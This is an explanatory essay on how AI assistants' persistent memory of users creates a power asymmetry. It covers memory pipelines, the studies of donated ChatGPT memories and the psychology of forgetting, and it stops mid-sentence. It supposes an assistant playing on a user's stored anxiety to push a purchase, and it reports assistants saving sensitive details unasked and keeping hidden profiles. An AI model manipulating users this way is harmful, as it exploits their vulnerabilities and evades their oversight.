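# When an AI assistant remembers what its user has forgotten

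## What one-sided memory is and why it could be a form of power

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini can carry information about a user from one conversation into later ones, a feature providers call memory. *FORGETMENOT* (2026), an audit of commercial assistants, names seven products with this feature, six of which turn it on unless the user opts out. People forget much of what they say in conversation, so over months or years the assistant and the user come to retain very different amounts of their shared history. Some researchers argue that this difference gives the assistant, or the company behind it, a form of power over the user.

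Ruth, an invented user, asks an assistant in March for help with a household budget and mentions that she overspends late at night when she is anxious. The assistant's software saves the remark. By November Ruth has forgotten making it, and at 11:30 one night she asks the same assistant whether a $900 coat is good value. The assistant's answer can draw on the remark, and Ruth has no way to allow for that when she reads it.

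Ruth's situation is a case of one-sided relational knowledge, meaning knowledge of a shared history that only one partner can recall and use. Ruth may still know that she shops when she is anxious. But she has forgotten that she told the assistant, so she has no reason to suspect that its advice about the coat has something to do with her anxiety. In a worse version, she has also forgotten that she shops when she is anxious, while the assistant still has a record of it.

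ChatGPT does store entries like Ruth's. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined 2,050 memory entries from the accounts of people who had obtained their data under European data protection law and donated it. The researchers found no request to remember anything for 96% of the entries, and 52% contained psychological information, such as a fear of failure over major career decisions. The first figure depends on a search for trigger words like "remember" and "store", which would miss an oddly worded request, and the second depends on labels that the model GPT-4o assigned. Even if both figures are somewhat off, it would still be ordinary for such a system to keep Ruth's remark without being asked.

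### Dorri and Zwick's account

*Memory Power Asymmetry in Human–AI Relationships* (Dorri and Zwick, 2025) introduced the term "memory power asymmetry" for a structural imbalance of power that arises when one party to a relationship is much better able to record, retain, retrieve and integrate the shared history, and can therefore use and interpret it selectively in ways the other cannot. The term concerns the history of the relationship, not general knowledge. The asymmetry results from how systems store and retrieve data, and exists whether or not anyone exploits it. It can favour either side. *Structured Distillation for Personalized Agent Memory* (2026) describes AI agents that start every session with no history and propose again what the user has already rejected, while the user remembers at least fragments.

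Dorri and Zwick divide the advantage into four dimensions, and Ruth's assistant does better on some than on others. *Persistence* is how long and how stably a memory lasts. The March entry stays until a person or a retention rule removes it, whereas Ruth forgot the remark within eight months.

*Accuracy* is how closely a memory matches what happened, and the assistant's advantage here is less certain. Dash and colleagues judged 84% of the ChatGPT entries to be directly grounded in what the user had said, so about one in six were not. If the software had recorded Ruth's remark as "has a shopping addiction", the error would have persisted and Ruth would have found it hard to dispute. So even an inaccurate record can give its holder leverage if the other party has no record.

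*Accessibility* is the ease of finding a memory and bringing it up at the right moment. Software can search Ruth's stored entries every time she types, but the model may not use them. *MemUse* (Sumida, Inoue and Kawahara, 2026) tested a system that correctly answered 78.8% of direct questions about past conversations but referred to only 7.9% of the same facts when users alluded to them in ordinary talk, though a fact can influence an answer without appearing in it. *Integration* is the linking of memories across time and topics. If Ruth asked about insomnia in June and about a credit card limit in September, the combined record shows a pattern that she never described to anyone.

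From this advantage the paper traces four routes to power:

- Strategic memory deployment is the selective use of past episodes to shape a present decision, as when the November answer brings up Ruth's anxiety, or leaves it out because mentioning it would lose a sale.
- Narrative control is authority over the story of what happened, which falls to whoever can produce an archive against the other party's fallible recollection.
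- Dependence asymmetry, an idea with roots in the sociologist Richard Emerson's theory of dependence, develops as Ruth leaves more of her remembering to the assistant, which can function without her memory.
- Vulnerability accumulation is the gradual build-up of a map of her fears, temptations and money troubles.

The paper is conceptual. It reports no data and offers all of this as propositions for others to test. One proposition is that well-being follows an inverted U as memory asymmetry grows. A moderate amount of asymmetry would help people keep commitments and track progress. Past some threshold, for instance when a system retains years of conversation across many areas of life and never forgets, more asymmetry would make people feel watched, dependent and tied to a fixed identity. The proposed threshold is lower for people who worry about privacy and higher for people who trust the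 provider. Since the paper gives no scale for the asymmetry and no value for the threshold, many different results would fit the curve.

The closest experiment found that the amount of memory made almost no difference to average user satisfaction. Sumida and colleagues had forty people talk to an AI diary companion for four months and randomly assigned each session one of seven memory set-ups, from a bare summary of earlier conversations to the full transcript. Average satisfaction under every set-up was within 0.06 standard deviations of satisfaction with the summary alone. This does not refute the inverted U, because the study measured satisfaction with sessions rather than well-being, every set-up included the summary, and the set-up changed from session to session, so nobody had one level of memory long enough to become dependent on it or wary of it. The study did find a hint of the benefit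 on the rising side of the curve. In 48 sessions where users referred back to something, they gave ratings about half a standard deviation higher when the reply showed that the system remembered. This is a correlation in a small sample, but it fits the common experience that repeating oneself is tiresome.

### Three neighbouring ideas

Memory power asymmetry is easy to confuse with information asymmetry, loss of privacy and surveillance because they overlap in practice, but each can occur without the others.

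When a used-car dealer knows that the gearbox is failing and the buyer doesn't, there is an information asymmetry between them, but they have no history together, and nobody has watched the buyer or exposed her secrets. If hackers publish the record of a customer's single purchase from an online pharmacy, she loses privacy, but she knows what she bought as well as anyone does, and the pharmacy has no long relationship with her to exploit. A guard who watches a public square through a clearly marked camera that doesn't record is carrying out surveillance, but he sees only what any passer-by could see and forgets most of it by the next day.

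Ruth's case can lack all three features. She volunteered the remark, the company may never show it to anyone else, and nobody monitors her outside the chat. She also knew everything in the assistant's records when she supplied it. Dorri and Zwick consider this last point the most important, stressing that both parties were present when the information was created.

By November the company's system has information that Ruth does not, so a sceptic could answer that this is an information asymmetry like any other. That seems right for a single evening, but over time the gap can reopen and grow. A dealer who tells the buyer about the gearbox closes the gap for that sale, whereas an assistant that reminds Ruth of her remark closes it only until she forgets again, and every further conversation gives her more to forget.

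### Power held, power used, and by whom

Even if the company never uses the March remark against Ruth, philosophers in the republican tradition would say that it may still have power over her. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) explains, they take domination to be a discretionary power to interfere with another person's choices, whether or not that power is used. A slaveholder who happens to leave enslaved people alone still dominates them. Hamilton's *Digital Domination* (2025) applies this idea to advertising and social media algorithms. It uses the philosopher Philip Pettit's test, under which one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere, with impunity and at will, in certain choices that the other is in a position to make.

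Ruth's assistant plausibly meets part of that test. Pettit counts misrepresenting someone's options as interference, and an answer that played on her anxiety to make the coat seem urgent would do that. It is less clear whether the company could do it with impunity, which depends on whether a regulator, an auditor or Ruth herself could find out and make the company face consequences.

Critics think the republican view counts too many relationships as domination. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists their examples, including the gentle giant who could overpower his neighbours and the caregiver who could harm a patient but never would. By the same reasoning, an old friend who remembers Ruth's confidences would dominate her. Some critics would therefore count only actual or attempted interference as domination. Republicans can reply that domination requires the power to interfere without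 risk of sanction, which most friends and caregivers lack. They can also reply that the critics' definition overlooks people who escape interference only by flattering the powerful or avoiding them.

Dorri and Zwick expect memory to work in this second way: a user who believes that an assistant will remember everything may censor herself even if nobody has misused anything she said. But Ruth cannot hold back a remark she has already made, and because she has forgotten it, she is less aware of the record that might make her careful. Unused power may therefore affect a wary user every day but hardly affect Ruth until somebody uses it, and then she will be less prepared than the wary user. Showing that a company holds such power means looking at what it stores and what restrains it, while showing that the power has been used means comparing the assistant's answers with and without the stored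 entry.

If one-sided memory is a form of power, that power may belong to the company rather than the assistant. "The assistant remembers" is shorthand. The company's software keeps the entry and gives it to the model, the program that writes the reply. The model itself ordinarily retains nothing from March. The company decides how long to keep entries, which of them the model receives and what the product is meant to achieve. Dorri and Zwick tend not to separate the company from the assistant, writing sometimes of an AI-enabled firm and sometimes simply of the AI.

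Many republicans would insist on the separation, because they hold that only agents can dominate. Hamilton reports that Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram argue that algorithms have no will and so cannot be dominating agents, but also warn that an algorithm may merely transmit the will of its creators. Other theorists allow that systems can dominate without a dominating agent, and the encyclopedia mentions warehouse workers whose workloads and dismissals are decided by an algorithm, with no one to appeal to. Ruth's case doesn't depend on this dispute, because even if a model wrote a manipulative answer about the coat that nobody at the company intended, the company would still be the one able to delete the entry or change the system.

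### How much of this is new

The general idea goes back at least to Viktor Mayer-Schönberger's 2009 book *Delete*, which argued that cheap storage had made remembering the default and was moving control over personal information away from individuals. In a review titled *Viktor Mayer-Schönberger, Delete*, Smith (2010) found the point about power already familiar from earlier work on privacy and surveillance, and thought the book romanticised the more forgetful past.

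Records that outlast memory existed long before AI assistants. In *If My Memory Serves Me Well* (2024), the cognitive psychologist Storms tested his own memory of 24 years of diary entries that he had not reread. He remembered 1,625 of the 2,542 events, or 63.9%. On a seven-point scale of remembering, events averaged 3.31 and reflections averaged 1.55. Ruth's remark about anxiety and spending resembles a reflection more than an event. But Storms owned his diary and could open it whenever he liked. People can also have that choice when others write the diary for them. *A story with gaps*, a study of intensive-care survivors, includes a 24-year-old man who knew that other people had written in a notebook for him, and roughly who they were, but who preferred not to read it for the moment.

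Doctors' notes show more clearly that one-sided memory of intimate matters did not begin with AI. Patients commonly forget or misunderstand 40–80% of what physicians tell them, according to the review *Effects of Physicians' Information Giving on Patient Outcomes*. The clinician, however, has written notes, which *Open AI meets open notes* describes as traditionally a memory aid for clinicians. These notes also contain impressions that the clinician never voiced. Patients in many countries have a legal right to copies, but *Patients, clinicians and open notes* (Blease, Salmi and colleagues, 2021) calls the process of getting them time-consuming and burdensome, and says that many patients can read their notes online in around ten countries.

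Some of the best evidence that such a gap bears on power comes from health systems that let patients read their clinical notes. Denneson, Cromer and colleagues (2017), in *A Qualitative Analysis of How Online Access to Mental Health Notes*, interviewed 28 mental health clinicians and nurses at the US Veterans Health Administration. Many saw power becoming more equal once patients could read their records, and some began to write vaguer notes. Walker, Leveille and colleagues (2019), in *OpenNotes After 7 Years*, surveyed 22,947 patients who had read their notes. Of these, 66% rated reading them very important for remembering the plan of care, and 70% for feeling in control of their care. Both studies measure perceptions, and only about a fifth of the patients invited to the survey replied. Among 763 patients who had not read their notes, about half said they had forgotten or never known that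 the notes were available, so forgetting can keep people from using even a record that is open to them.

Customer records are the third precedent, and Dorri and Zwick concede that these have always created asymmetries. Ruth's bank has long been able to see that she buys things at midnight, but it did not have her explanation and was not talking with her while she decided. Dash and colleagues similarly contrast older platforms, which infer interests from behaviour and mediate between other parties, with conversational systems, which build memory from what users say about themselves and then take part in the discussion.

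It is therefore new for one system to receive a confidence, keep it, and later advise the person who has forgotten giving it, on any subject she raises. A doctor does much of this too, but within one area of life and under a duty of confidentiality. A patient can also ask the doctor to leave something out, as some of the patients Denneson and colleagues interviewed did. Assistants handle that request less well. *What should AI forget?* (2026) observes that existing controls only partly let a user share information for a current task while keeping it out of lasting memory, and *FORGETMENOT* distinguishes stored memory that users can see from internal memory that may stay hidden from them.

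## How assistants record, summarise and recall a user's history

Several pieces of software process Ruth's March remark before it can affect the answer she gets in November, and each can drop or change part of it. As Uddin, Shubham and colleagues explain in *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026), the model that writes the answers keeps a record of a conversation only until the conversation ends. The model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it responds, normally stay the same however long Ruth talks to it.

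Conversations can also affect a model's weights, more slowly, through training. According to OpenAI's current help page, *Memory in ChatGPT*, the company may use chats and remembered information from personal accounts to improve its models when the setting "Improve the model for everyone" is on. That kind of training produces a new model for all users and does not explain how the assistant knows in November what Ruth typed in March.

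### From a remark to an answer

The provider first stores the chat. This transcript is the fullest record in the process, though it contains only what passed through the chat window. It includes Ruth's words about overspending but not the bank statement on her desk, and it may not show whether she was half joking. A model can use the transcript only if software supplies it, and months of chats are usually too long to supply with every question, so the software has to condense them, search them or both.

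Assistants condense a user's history in two main ways. The model can write a short note during the conversation using a tool, called "bio" in ChatGPT. This note is a saved memory, a separate entry that the user can list and delete. In background synthesis, an automatic process later reads many past chats and writes an updated description of the user.

Much of the distortion arises when the software infers something about a user from a message. In an example from Dash and colleagues, a user asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT saved the entry "User likes Nirvana." That is a fair guess, but the user might have been making a playlist for someone else. Another user asked for cheap meals that would give him more energy, and the entry recorded that he wanted to improve his energy levels by adjusting his diet. Ruth's remark, "I overspend late at night when I'm anxious", could similarly lose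 its qualifiers and become "User struggles with overspending", which is broader and less kind.

Condensing can also remove the assistant's half of the conversation. In a later post, the software developer Simon Willison noted that ChatGPT's 2025 memory of past chats left out the model's replies. He was relieved, because this made a bad answer in one chat less likely to affect the next. But if the assistant had told Ruth in March that an occasional late-night purchase was nothing to worry about, such a record would include her worry but not the reassurance.

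The stored entry is then separated from the conversation it came from. OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*, which introduced the feature, explains that memories are not linked to specific conversations, so an entry can remain after the chat that gave it its meaning is gone. Someone who later reads "struggles with overspending" cannot tell from the entry alone whether Ruth said it once in passing or every week.

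At the recall step, the software can give the model a user profile, a condensed description of the user, at the start of every chat. This makes the information hard to miss, but it also brings Ruth's spending into conversations about her garden. The software can also search the stored material for text that seems relevant to the current question. A common method converts each piece of text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then fetches the pieces whose numbers are closest to those of the question. Anything the search doesn't fetch has no effect on the answer, even though the provider still has it.

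Finally, the model reads the recalled text together with the new question and writes its reply. The user sees the question and the reply but usually not everything in between. Willison discovered this when he asked ChatGPT to dress his dog in a pelican costume and got a picture with a sign for Half Moon Bay, where he lives, in the background.

### ChatGPT since 2024

ChatGPT's memory began in April 2024 as a list of saved memories. *Dreaming*, OpenAI's June 2026 announcement of the current system, describes how the first version wrote entries only during a conversation and relied on strong cues, such as an instruction to remember a trip to Singapore. It compares using that version to talking to someone who took a few notes and forgot everything else. The entries also went out of date, so a user who once asked where to have dinner in Singapore might still get Singapore restaurants after flying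 home.

In April 2025 OpenAI added a first version of background synthesis, which it calls "dreaming", alongside the list. In *I really don’t like ChatGPT’s new memory dossier*, Willison (2025) drew on an investigation by Johann Rehberger and concluded that ChatGPT now kept a detailed summary of his conversations and inserted it into every new chat. He got the model to print the summary, which covered his programming interests, cooking and fondness for pelicans, often with the months in which he had discussed them.

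The printout also contained things that Willison had never told ChatGPT. It included his average message length, a count of 11 active days in the previous 30, and a rating of his last 121 messages, with 30 classed as good interactions and 9 as bad. A model can make errors when it prints its own instructions, but these would be odd details to invent. So a profile can contain facts that the user never knew, rather than forgot. Willison mainly complained about losing control. He had been able to read the old notes and delete the unhelpful ones, but the new summary affected his chats without his being able to see what was in it.

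The June 2026 version makes background synthesis the main system. The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* describes the visible result as a prose profile sorted into categories such as work, hobbies and travel, instead of a list of facts. OpenAI calls this page the memory summary. The page may omit details that ChatGPT can still use. Depending on the user's plan and region, the system can also use files and connected apps such as Gmail. OpenAI released it first to paying users in the United States. Extending it to free users became practical because the computing power needed to serve them fell roughly fivefold.

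OpenAI evaluates memory against three goals, and The Decoder reports the scores:

- Carrying context forward means using a fact from an earlier chat when a new question calls for it, such as which camera the user owns. The success rate rose from 41.5% for the 2024 system to 67.9% in 2025 and 82.8% in 2026.
- Following preferences means acting on what the user likes or has ruled out, for example by giving a vegetarian meatless recipes. The score rose from 31.4% to 71.3%.
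- Staying current means allowing for the passage of time, so that a birthday party planned for next Saturday does not stay in the future for ever. The score rose from 52.2% in 2025 to 75.1% in 2026.

These are large improvements in two years, although the newest system still fails about one in six recall tests and one in four of those that depend on time. All three goals concern how well ChatGPT remembers, not whether the user still knows what it remembers. A system could therefore score 100% on each while the gap between what Ruth remembers and what her assistant remembers kept growing.

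Automatic updates also make the record harder to check. The software now revises "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July 2026" without the user asking. An entry in the old list generally stayed as written until something triggered a change, but a synthesised profile can change in the background. If Ruth read her profile in April and found it fair, she could not assume it would read the same way in November.

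### Claude and Gemini

While OpenAI has gone from separate entries to a continuous synthesis, Anthropic has moved in nearly the opposite direction. Claude's earlier memory was a single synthesis of the user's chats, updated every 24 hours, and some business customers still have this design. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* announced that Claude now adds to memory during the conversation and stores it as a list of short files, one for each topic. If a user mentions that a deadline has moved to September, the next chat can start from the new date.

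According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, Claude's memory is on by default for the Free, Pro and Max plans and off for Team and Enterprise organisations until an owner turns it on. Claude saves information about sensitive topics such as health, religion or politics only if the user opts in, and it shows a notice each time. It refuses to save some information even on request, including government ID numbers, criminal history and immigration status.

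Under these rules, Claude should leave Ruth's anxiety out of its memory if it classes the remark as being about health, though it might still save that she is trying to keep to a budget. The protection for sensitive topics applies only to this memory, so the original chat would remain in her history. Paying users can have Claude search their past chats, and this feature is also on by default, so a question like "What did we say about my spending?" could bring back the whole remark.

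*How to see and delete what Gemini knows about you* (Ellis, 2026) explains that Google's Gemini draws on connected apps as well as chats. A recently launched memory summary shows users what it has stored, including where they live, their interests and their health. Ellis found that Gemini's memory is not always consistent, and that asking it does not always reveal how much it has stored. The summary is available only in English, so when she told Gemini in Afrikaans that she had two cats, this appeared in English. A translated and condensed record is harder for a user to recognise as something she said. Most assistants in the *FORGETMENOT* audit have memory turned on by default, but Ellis does not say whether Gemini does.

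### What ChatGPT saved about real users

The most detailed evidence of what these records contain comes from donated ChatGPT accounts studied by Dash and colleagues. They used Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, to recruit 80 users who each had at least 100 conversations and 90 days of active use. They found each time the "bio" tool had updated a user's memory and matched the update to the message just before it. This produced 2,050 entries from 65 of the 80 people. The conversations that produced those entries contained 22,971 user messages, so even there ChatGPT saved something from only about one message in eleven.

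Only 84 entries, or 4%, followed a message in which the researchers' keyword search detected a request to remember something, and 25 participants had made at least one such request. The search could miss oddly worded requests, and it could mistake "help me save money" for one. It may also have missed requests in Italian or German, because the paper lists only English search terms and 30 of the 65 people with entries mainly used other languages. Even if the search missed several requests for each one it found, the system would still have created most entries without being asked.

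That finding partly conflicts with OpenAI's own descriptions. A help page, *How does “Reference saved memories” work?*, defines saved memories as details that the user has explicitly asked ChatGPT to remember. The company's main memory page adds that ChatGPT may also save useful context by itself. In the donated accounts, ChatGPT saved nearly all the memories in this second way.

The researchers had GPT-4o label the entries using definitions from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. It labelled 28% of entries as containing personal data and 7% as containing special-category data, the more protected kind that includes health, religion and political opinions. Of the participants, 54% had at least one special-category entry and 35% had one about health. Yet OpenAI had said that it trained ChatGPT not to remember sensitive information proactively. The labels are fairly rough. When two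 of the researchers labelled 100 entries by hand, they agreed with each other 88% of the time and with the model 74% of the time.

The labels for psychological content were more reliable, with 93% agreement between people and the model, but the category is broad. It covered 52% of entries, and nearly three quarters of those expressed a desire, which includes ordinary preferences and goals. Emotions appeared in 14% of the entries with psychological content, or roughly 7% of all entries. An entry about Ruth's anxiety would be one of these. The researchers observe that ChatGPT favoured lasting aims over passing moods, in line with OpenAI's policy. That makes the record more useful for planning a project, and also to anyone who wants to know what a person is striving for.

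The finding that 84% of entries were grounded in what users said needs the most care. It measures how much of an entry's wording appears somewhere in the user's history. The researchers included earlier memories in that history, so an entry could score well by repeating what ChatGPT had already written. The overlap was 47% when they compared entries only with the messages that triggered them. Shared words also don't guarantee a shared meaning. For example, "User likes Nirvana" takes its most important word from the request.

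A second test measured accuracy more directly. GPT-4o judged whether each entry followed from the user's history and rated 77% as stated or paraphrased, 14% as reasonable inferences, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. Some of the low ratings were undeserved, because the user had uploaded a file that GPT-4o could not see. The share of entries with little or no basis was therefore probably below one in ten, rather than the one in six that the 84% figure seems to imply. A long list would still contain some errors, and the user, who is best placed to notice them, may not remember the conversation.

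The study covers 80 paid volunteers, nearly all from the United States and Europe, and only the entries that the "bio" tool wrote. It therefore describes the saved-memory system, not the profile that Willison printed in 2025 or the 2026 design. One experiment gives some indication of what systems that read everything might record. The researchers had open models imitate ChatGPT's note-taking on all the messages, instead of only the one in eleven that ChatGPT had chosen. The share of entries with sensitive information rose from 28% to 32–35%, and the share with psychological content rose from 52% to 55–59%. A process that reads all of Ruth's chats would thus gather many more facts about her, and they would be slightly more personal on average.

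Garimella's *What does ChatGPT remember about you?* analysed a larger collection of accounts, with 12,112 saved memories from 766 people, including users in India, Brazil and Pakistan. About 65% of the memories held nothing more sensitive than a preference, a project or a working style, such as a wish for concise answers. Only 0.6% showed any sign that the user had asked for them. GPT-5 assigned these labels, and if it saw only the memories, it would have missed requests that left no trace in their wording. But this method did not depend on a list of keywords, and it also found that the system wrote nearly all the memories unprompted.

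Garimella counted 84 highly sensitive entries, 0.7% of the total, among 46 users. They included lists of psychiatric drugs with doses, a record of missed mortgage payments and threatened foreclosure, and a student's database username and password. Remembering the password probably would not have made later conversations more helpful.

Garimella rated 83% of the 577 people with at least three entries as being at medium risk of identification from their entries combined, and 2.3% at high risk, though most individual entries were harmless. The lists also showed 13.5% of these people relying on ChatGPT for financial advice and 8% relying on it for mental health support to a degree that GPT-5 judged to be dependency. More than a quarter of all 766 users had entries that identified someone else, such as a child, a spouse or a former partner. Those people had not taken part in the conversations,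 so they would have no reason to ask what ChatGPT had saved about them.

Garimella calls the analysis a first pass whose results may not be fully correct. It took a few hours with AI coding tools and cost less than $10, so anyone who holds thousands of these entries can now search them cheaply for signs of illness, debt or dependence.

### Assistants also forget

The transcripts may last for years, but an assistant's working memory of them is unreliable. Uddin and colleagues tested this with Memora, a set of simulated conversations in which ten invented professionals add, change and withdraw information over a week, a month or three months. Most earlier tests checked whether a system could find one old fact, while Memora also checks whether the system has stopped using facts that are no longer true.

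Its score combines the two:

$$\text{FAMA} = \max\bigl(0,\ \text{MPA} - \lambda\,(1 - \text{FAA})\bigr), \qquad \lambda = \frac{N_{\text{forget}}}{N_{\text{presence}} + N_{\text{forget}}}$$

FAMA stands for forgetting-aware memory accuracy. MPA is the share of required current facts that the answer includes, and FAA is the share of outdated facts that it leaves out. The weight λ is the proportion of the question's checks that concern outdated facts. Suppose an answer should include four current facts and avoid one old one. If it includes three of the four but also uses the old one, MPA is 0.75, FAA is 0 and λ is 1/5. The score is then 0.75 − 0.2 = 0.55, compared with 0.75 on a conventional test.

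The researchers tested six memory systems, each of which stored information from the conversations and retrieved it for a model to use. On questions that asked for stored facts, the best score out of 100 was 71.8 for the week-long histories, 44.1 for the month-long ones and 40.8 for the three-month ones. As the histories grew, the systems also lost a larger share of their points for reusing outdated information. On average, they lost about 12% of the points they had earned for including the right facts with the week-long histories and about 29% with the three-month ones. Of 25 bad recommendations that the researchers examined, 16 occurred because the system failed to drop an old preference. In one case, the system suggested a historical biography to a user who had moved from non-fiction to contemporary fiction.

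The systems did worst on questions that required combining facts from many conversations, which Dorri and Zwick call integration. After three months, the best score on these questions was 11 out of 100. In all 25 errors examined, the system had retrieved only some of the necessary facts. For example, when a user had logged a series of expenses, the system replied vaguely that she was within budget instead of working out how much she had left.

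Current products probably perform better than the six systems tested. Those systems wrote their answers with GPT-4o-mini, a small model that is now well out of date, and the simulated users held about 22 conversations a day, which few real people do. But the simulation makes changes explicit, whereas real users often leave them to be inferred. Uddin and colleagues argue that this makes real use harder for a memory system than their test.

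Some errors occur before the model sees anything, so a better model does not necessarily prevent them. *StaleBench* (2026) tested search by similarity on real facts that had changed over time, and found that it returned the outdated version 53% of the time. Suppose Ruth said in April that her card limit was $2,000 and in September that it was $5,000. Both statements are about equally similar to a question about her card limit, and similarity does not show which is newer, so the search is about as likely to return the old limit as the new one. Developers can add mechanisms that favour newer facts, as several deployed systems do, but these have to detect that the two statements concern the same thing.

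Even an assistant that recognises a change may not act on it. *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not* (2026) discusses a benchmark in which users reveal changes indirectly, such as by mentioning that they are setting up utilities in a new apartment in Austin when their recorded home is in Seattle. A prototype worked out the user's current situation 91% of the time but adapted its answers to open-ended requests only 32% of the time. In about two thirds of the failures, the newer information was in the model's context when it answered. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) lists staleness and contradiction among the typical failures of stored facts about users, and finds that they get worse over longer periods.

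So "never forgets" describes the provider's archive better than the assistant that draws on it. The assistant's lapses do not simply cancel its advantage over the user, because some are much easier to catch than others. A person at home in California will notice if ChatGPT sends her to a restaurant in Singapore. But if Ruth stopped shopping at night over the summer, the assistant's advice in November could still assume the old habit without mentioning it, and she would have little reason to suspect that the assistant had ever recorded that habit.

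## What people forget about their own conversations

People remember surprisingly little of their own conversations, though an assistant's memory has gaps too. By November, Ruth could have forgotten that she overspends when she is anxious, that she told the assistant so, or that in March she had a different idea of what a coat should cost. Psychologists have studied these kinds of forgetting in separate experiments, and each matters in a different way to someone taking advice from a system that kept a record.

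### How much people recall

To measure memory for conversation, researchers usually record two people talking, later ask each of them to write down everything they remember, and compare these accounts with the recording. They count "idea units", the smallest pieces of talk that carry information or feeling, and accept the gist in place of the exact words. *How We Remember Conversation*, a 2018 review by Brown-Schmidt and Benjamin, describes an experiment that Stafford and Daly published in 1984. The 128 participants had unstructured seven-minute conversations, and five minutes later they recalled 10% of the idea units on average. The best participant recalled 40% and the worst none.

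Stafford, Burggraf and Sharkey (1987) added a longer delay. Their participants recalled about 10% of a conversation immediately afterwards and 4% a month later. The later accounts also contained more inferences and were less accurate.

More recent experiments have found better recall, though still of a minority of what people said. In *Remembering conversation in group settings*, Brown-Schmidt, Jaeger and colleagues (2024) analysed 60 five-minute conversations between young adults about music, television or living in Nashville. The participants then watched a 20-minute video on astrophysics and took an unexpected memory test. They recalled 30% of the ideas they had expressed and 23% of their partner's. Leaving aside comments and inferences, 95% of what they wrote down matched the recording.

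In *MEMCONS* (2023), an earlier experiment from the same laboratory, participants recalled 16.7% of their own contributions and 12.7% of their partner's after a week. Only 4.7% of the details were remembered by both partners.

Ruth would probably remember her remark better than these averages suggest. Most studies find that people remember their own words better than their partner's, although Stafford and colleagues found the reverse. Brown-Schmidt and Benjamin also report that people remember jokes and out-of-place remarks longer than routine talk, and an admission about anxiety is not routine.

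In *Conversational memory employing cued and free recall*, participants recalled about five times as much of a conversation with cues as without. So Ruth might well recognise her remark if the assistant quoted it. But the assistant can use the remark in an answer without quoting it, and her question about the coat may be a weak cue. Evans, Polyn and colleagues (2025) found in *The organization of memory for conversation* that people tend to recall a conversation in order and by topic, and Ruth made her remark while discussing a household budget.

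Humphreys (2003) had participants talk for five minutes with a close friend and with a stranger, and found that strangers recalled proportionately more of what was said. If the same is true of a familiar assistant, regular use could make any one chat harder for Ruth to recall. This is a guess, because all these experiments tested people talking to other people, and she was typing to a machine.

### Forgetting whom one has told

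A person can remember a fact and still forget having told it to someone. Psychologists use the term "destination memory" for people's memory of whom they told something. Gopie and MacLeod (2009), in *Destination Memory*, compared it with people's memory of who told them something. Thirty students each told 50 facts to photographs of 50 famous people, and another 30 "heard" the facts from the photographs. Both groups then saw pairs of faces and facts, half of them reshuffled, and judged which pairs were original.

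The researchers scored memory as the share of genuine pairs students accepted minus the share of false pairs they accepted, so guessing would score 0 and perfect memory 1. Students who had heard the facts scored 0.60, while those who had told them scored 0.44. In a second experiment, students who told the photographs facts about themselves, such as their zodiac sign, scored only 0.21, compared with 0.45 for students who told them general facts. Gopie and MacLeod argue that talking about oneself draws attention inward and leaves less for the listener. In line with this, the score rose from 0.36 to 0.50 in a third experiment when students said the famous person's name before telling them the fact.

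Pinto and Albuquerque (2023), in *The influence of information generation on destination memory*, repeated the comparison with 41 Portuguese students, using familiar proverbs instead of general facts. Students who had shared personal facts later recognised 97% of them, but they were much worse at remembering whom they had told. They accepted 64% of the genuine pairs of fact and listener and 44% of the false ones, for a score of 0.20.

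Ruth's memory is much the same, and forgetting the disclosure matters most in her case. If she remembered it, she could ask whether it had influenced the advice, or tell the assistant to ignore it.

The laboratory scores don't show how often this happens with assistants. One study in El Haj's *Destination memory* (2023), a review of the field, found that personal content had the opposite effect. Both younger and older adults were better at remembering whom they had told a fact when it was about themselves than when it was general. The review also reports better memory for familiar recipients and for distinctive ones, and an assistant that someone uses every day may be both. Ruth also has far fewer than 50 confidants to choose from. But she has to remember for eight months, whereas the students took their tests in the same session.

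She could also do without destination memory by assuming the assistant knows everything she has ever typed. This would make her cautious, but it would not tell her which of hundreds of remarks had led to a particular answer. The assumption would also often be wrong, since ChatGPT had saved memories from only a small share of the messages in the donated accounts.

### Forgetting that one thought otherwise

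*Poor metacognitive awareness of belief change* (Wolfe and Williams, 2018) summarises a classic experiment on memory for past opinions by Goethals and Reckman (1973). High school students gave their views on busing pupils between schools to achieve racial integration. They then discussed the subject in small groups of students who shared their view, plus a confederate of the researchers who argued strongly for the other side. The students moved towards the confederate's position. When they tried to recall their original views, their answers were closer to their new views than to the ones they had first reported.

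PsyBlog's *Our Secret Attitude Changes* adds that the discussions took place a couple of weeks after the first survey, and that a control group who skipped them remembered their original views correctly. Time alone therefore doesn't explain the errors. The students who had changed sides also said the discussion had not significantly affected their opinions.

Wolfe and Williams found a similar bias after a longer interval. In the first of their two experiments, 128 students rated how strongly they believed that spanking is an effective way to discipline a child. Seven to eleven weeks later, they read an article of about 1,900 words arguing for one side. Students who read an article opposing their view were more likely to change it, and students' recollections of their earlier beliefs leaned towards their current ones.

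Wolfe and Williams discuss an explanation by the psychologist Michael Ross, in which people work out their past opinion from their present one. In his account, people ask themselves what they think now and whether they are likely to have changed, and usually assume they have not.

Present feelings may also distort people's memories of what they used to think. *Self-serving biases shape the relationship between future thinking and remembering of elections* (2026) reports that a week after the US presidential election, Harris voters remembered having been more optimistic about the result than they had been, while Trump voters remembered having been more pessimistic. Both groups remembered their predictions as further from the actual result than they had been, so errors in remembering past beliefs do not always lean towards what people now know.

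Suppose that in March Ruth thought $300 was the most anyone should pay for a coat, and by November $900 seems normal to her. She may sincerely believe she has always thought so. If the assistant's own suggestions had gradually changed her standards, she would be much like the students whom the confederate persuaded, and might not notice the change. She could see the difference by rereading the March chat, if she had a reason to look at it.

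### An illustrative model of the gap

A simple model shows how forgetting adds up over a year. The numbers are invented, and "recalling" a disclosure here means remembering having made it. Ruth tells the assistant 10 things about herself each week. Of the disclosures that are *t* weeks old, she recalls the share

$$r(t) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+t}}$$

This is 71% after one week, 30% after ten weeks and 14% after a year. The curve falls quickly and then levels off, which is the general pattern of forgetting that Brown-Schmidt and Benjamin describe. After a year, when her disclosures are between 1 and 52 weeks old, the total she recalls is

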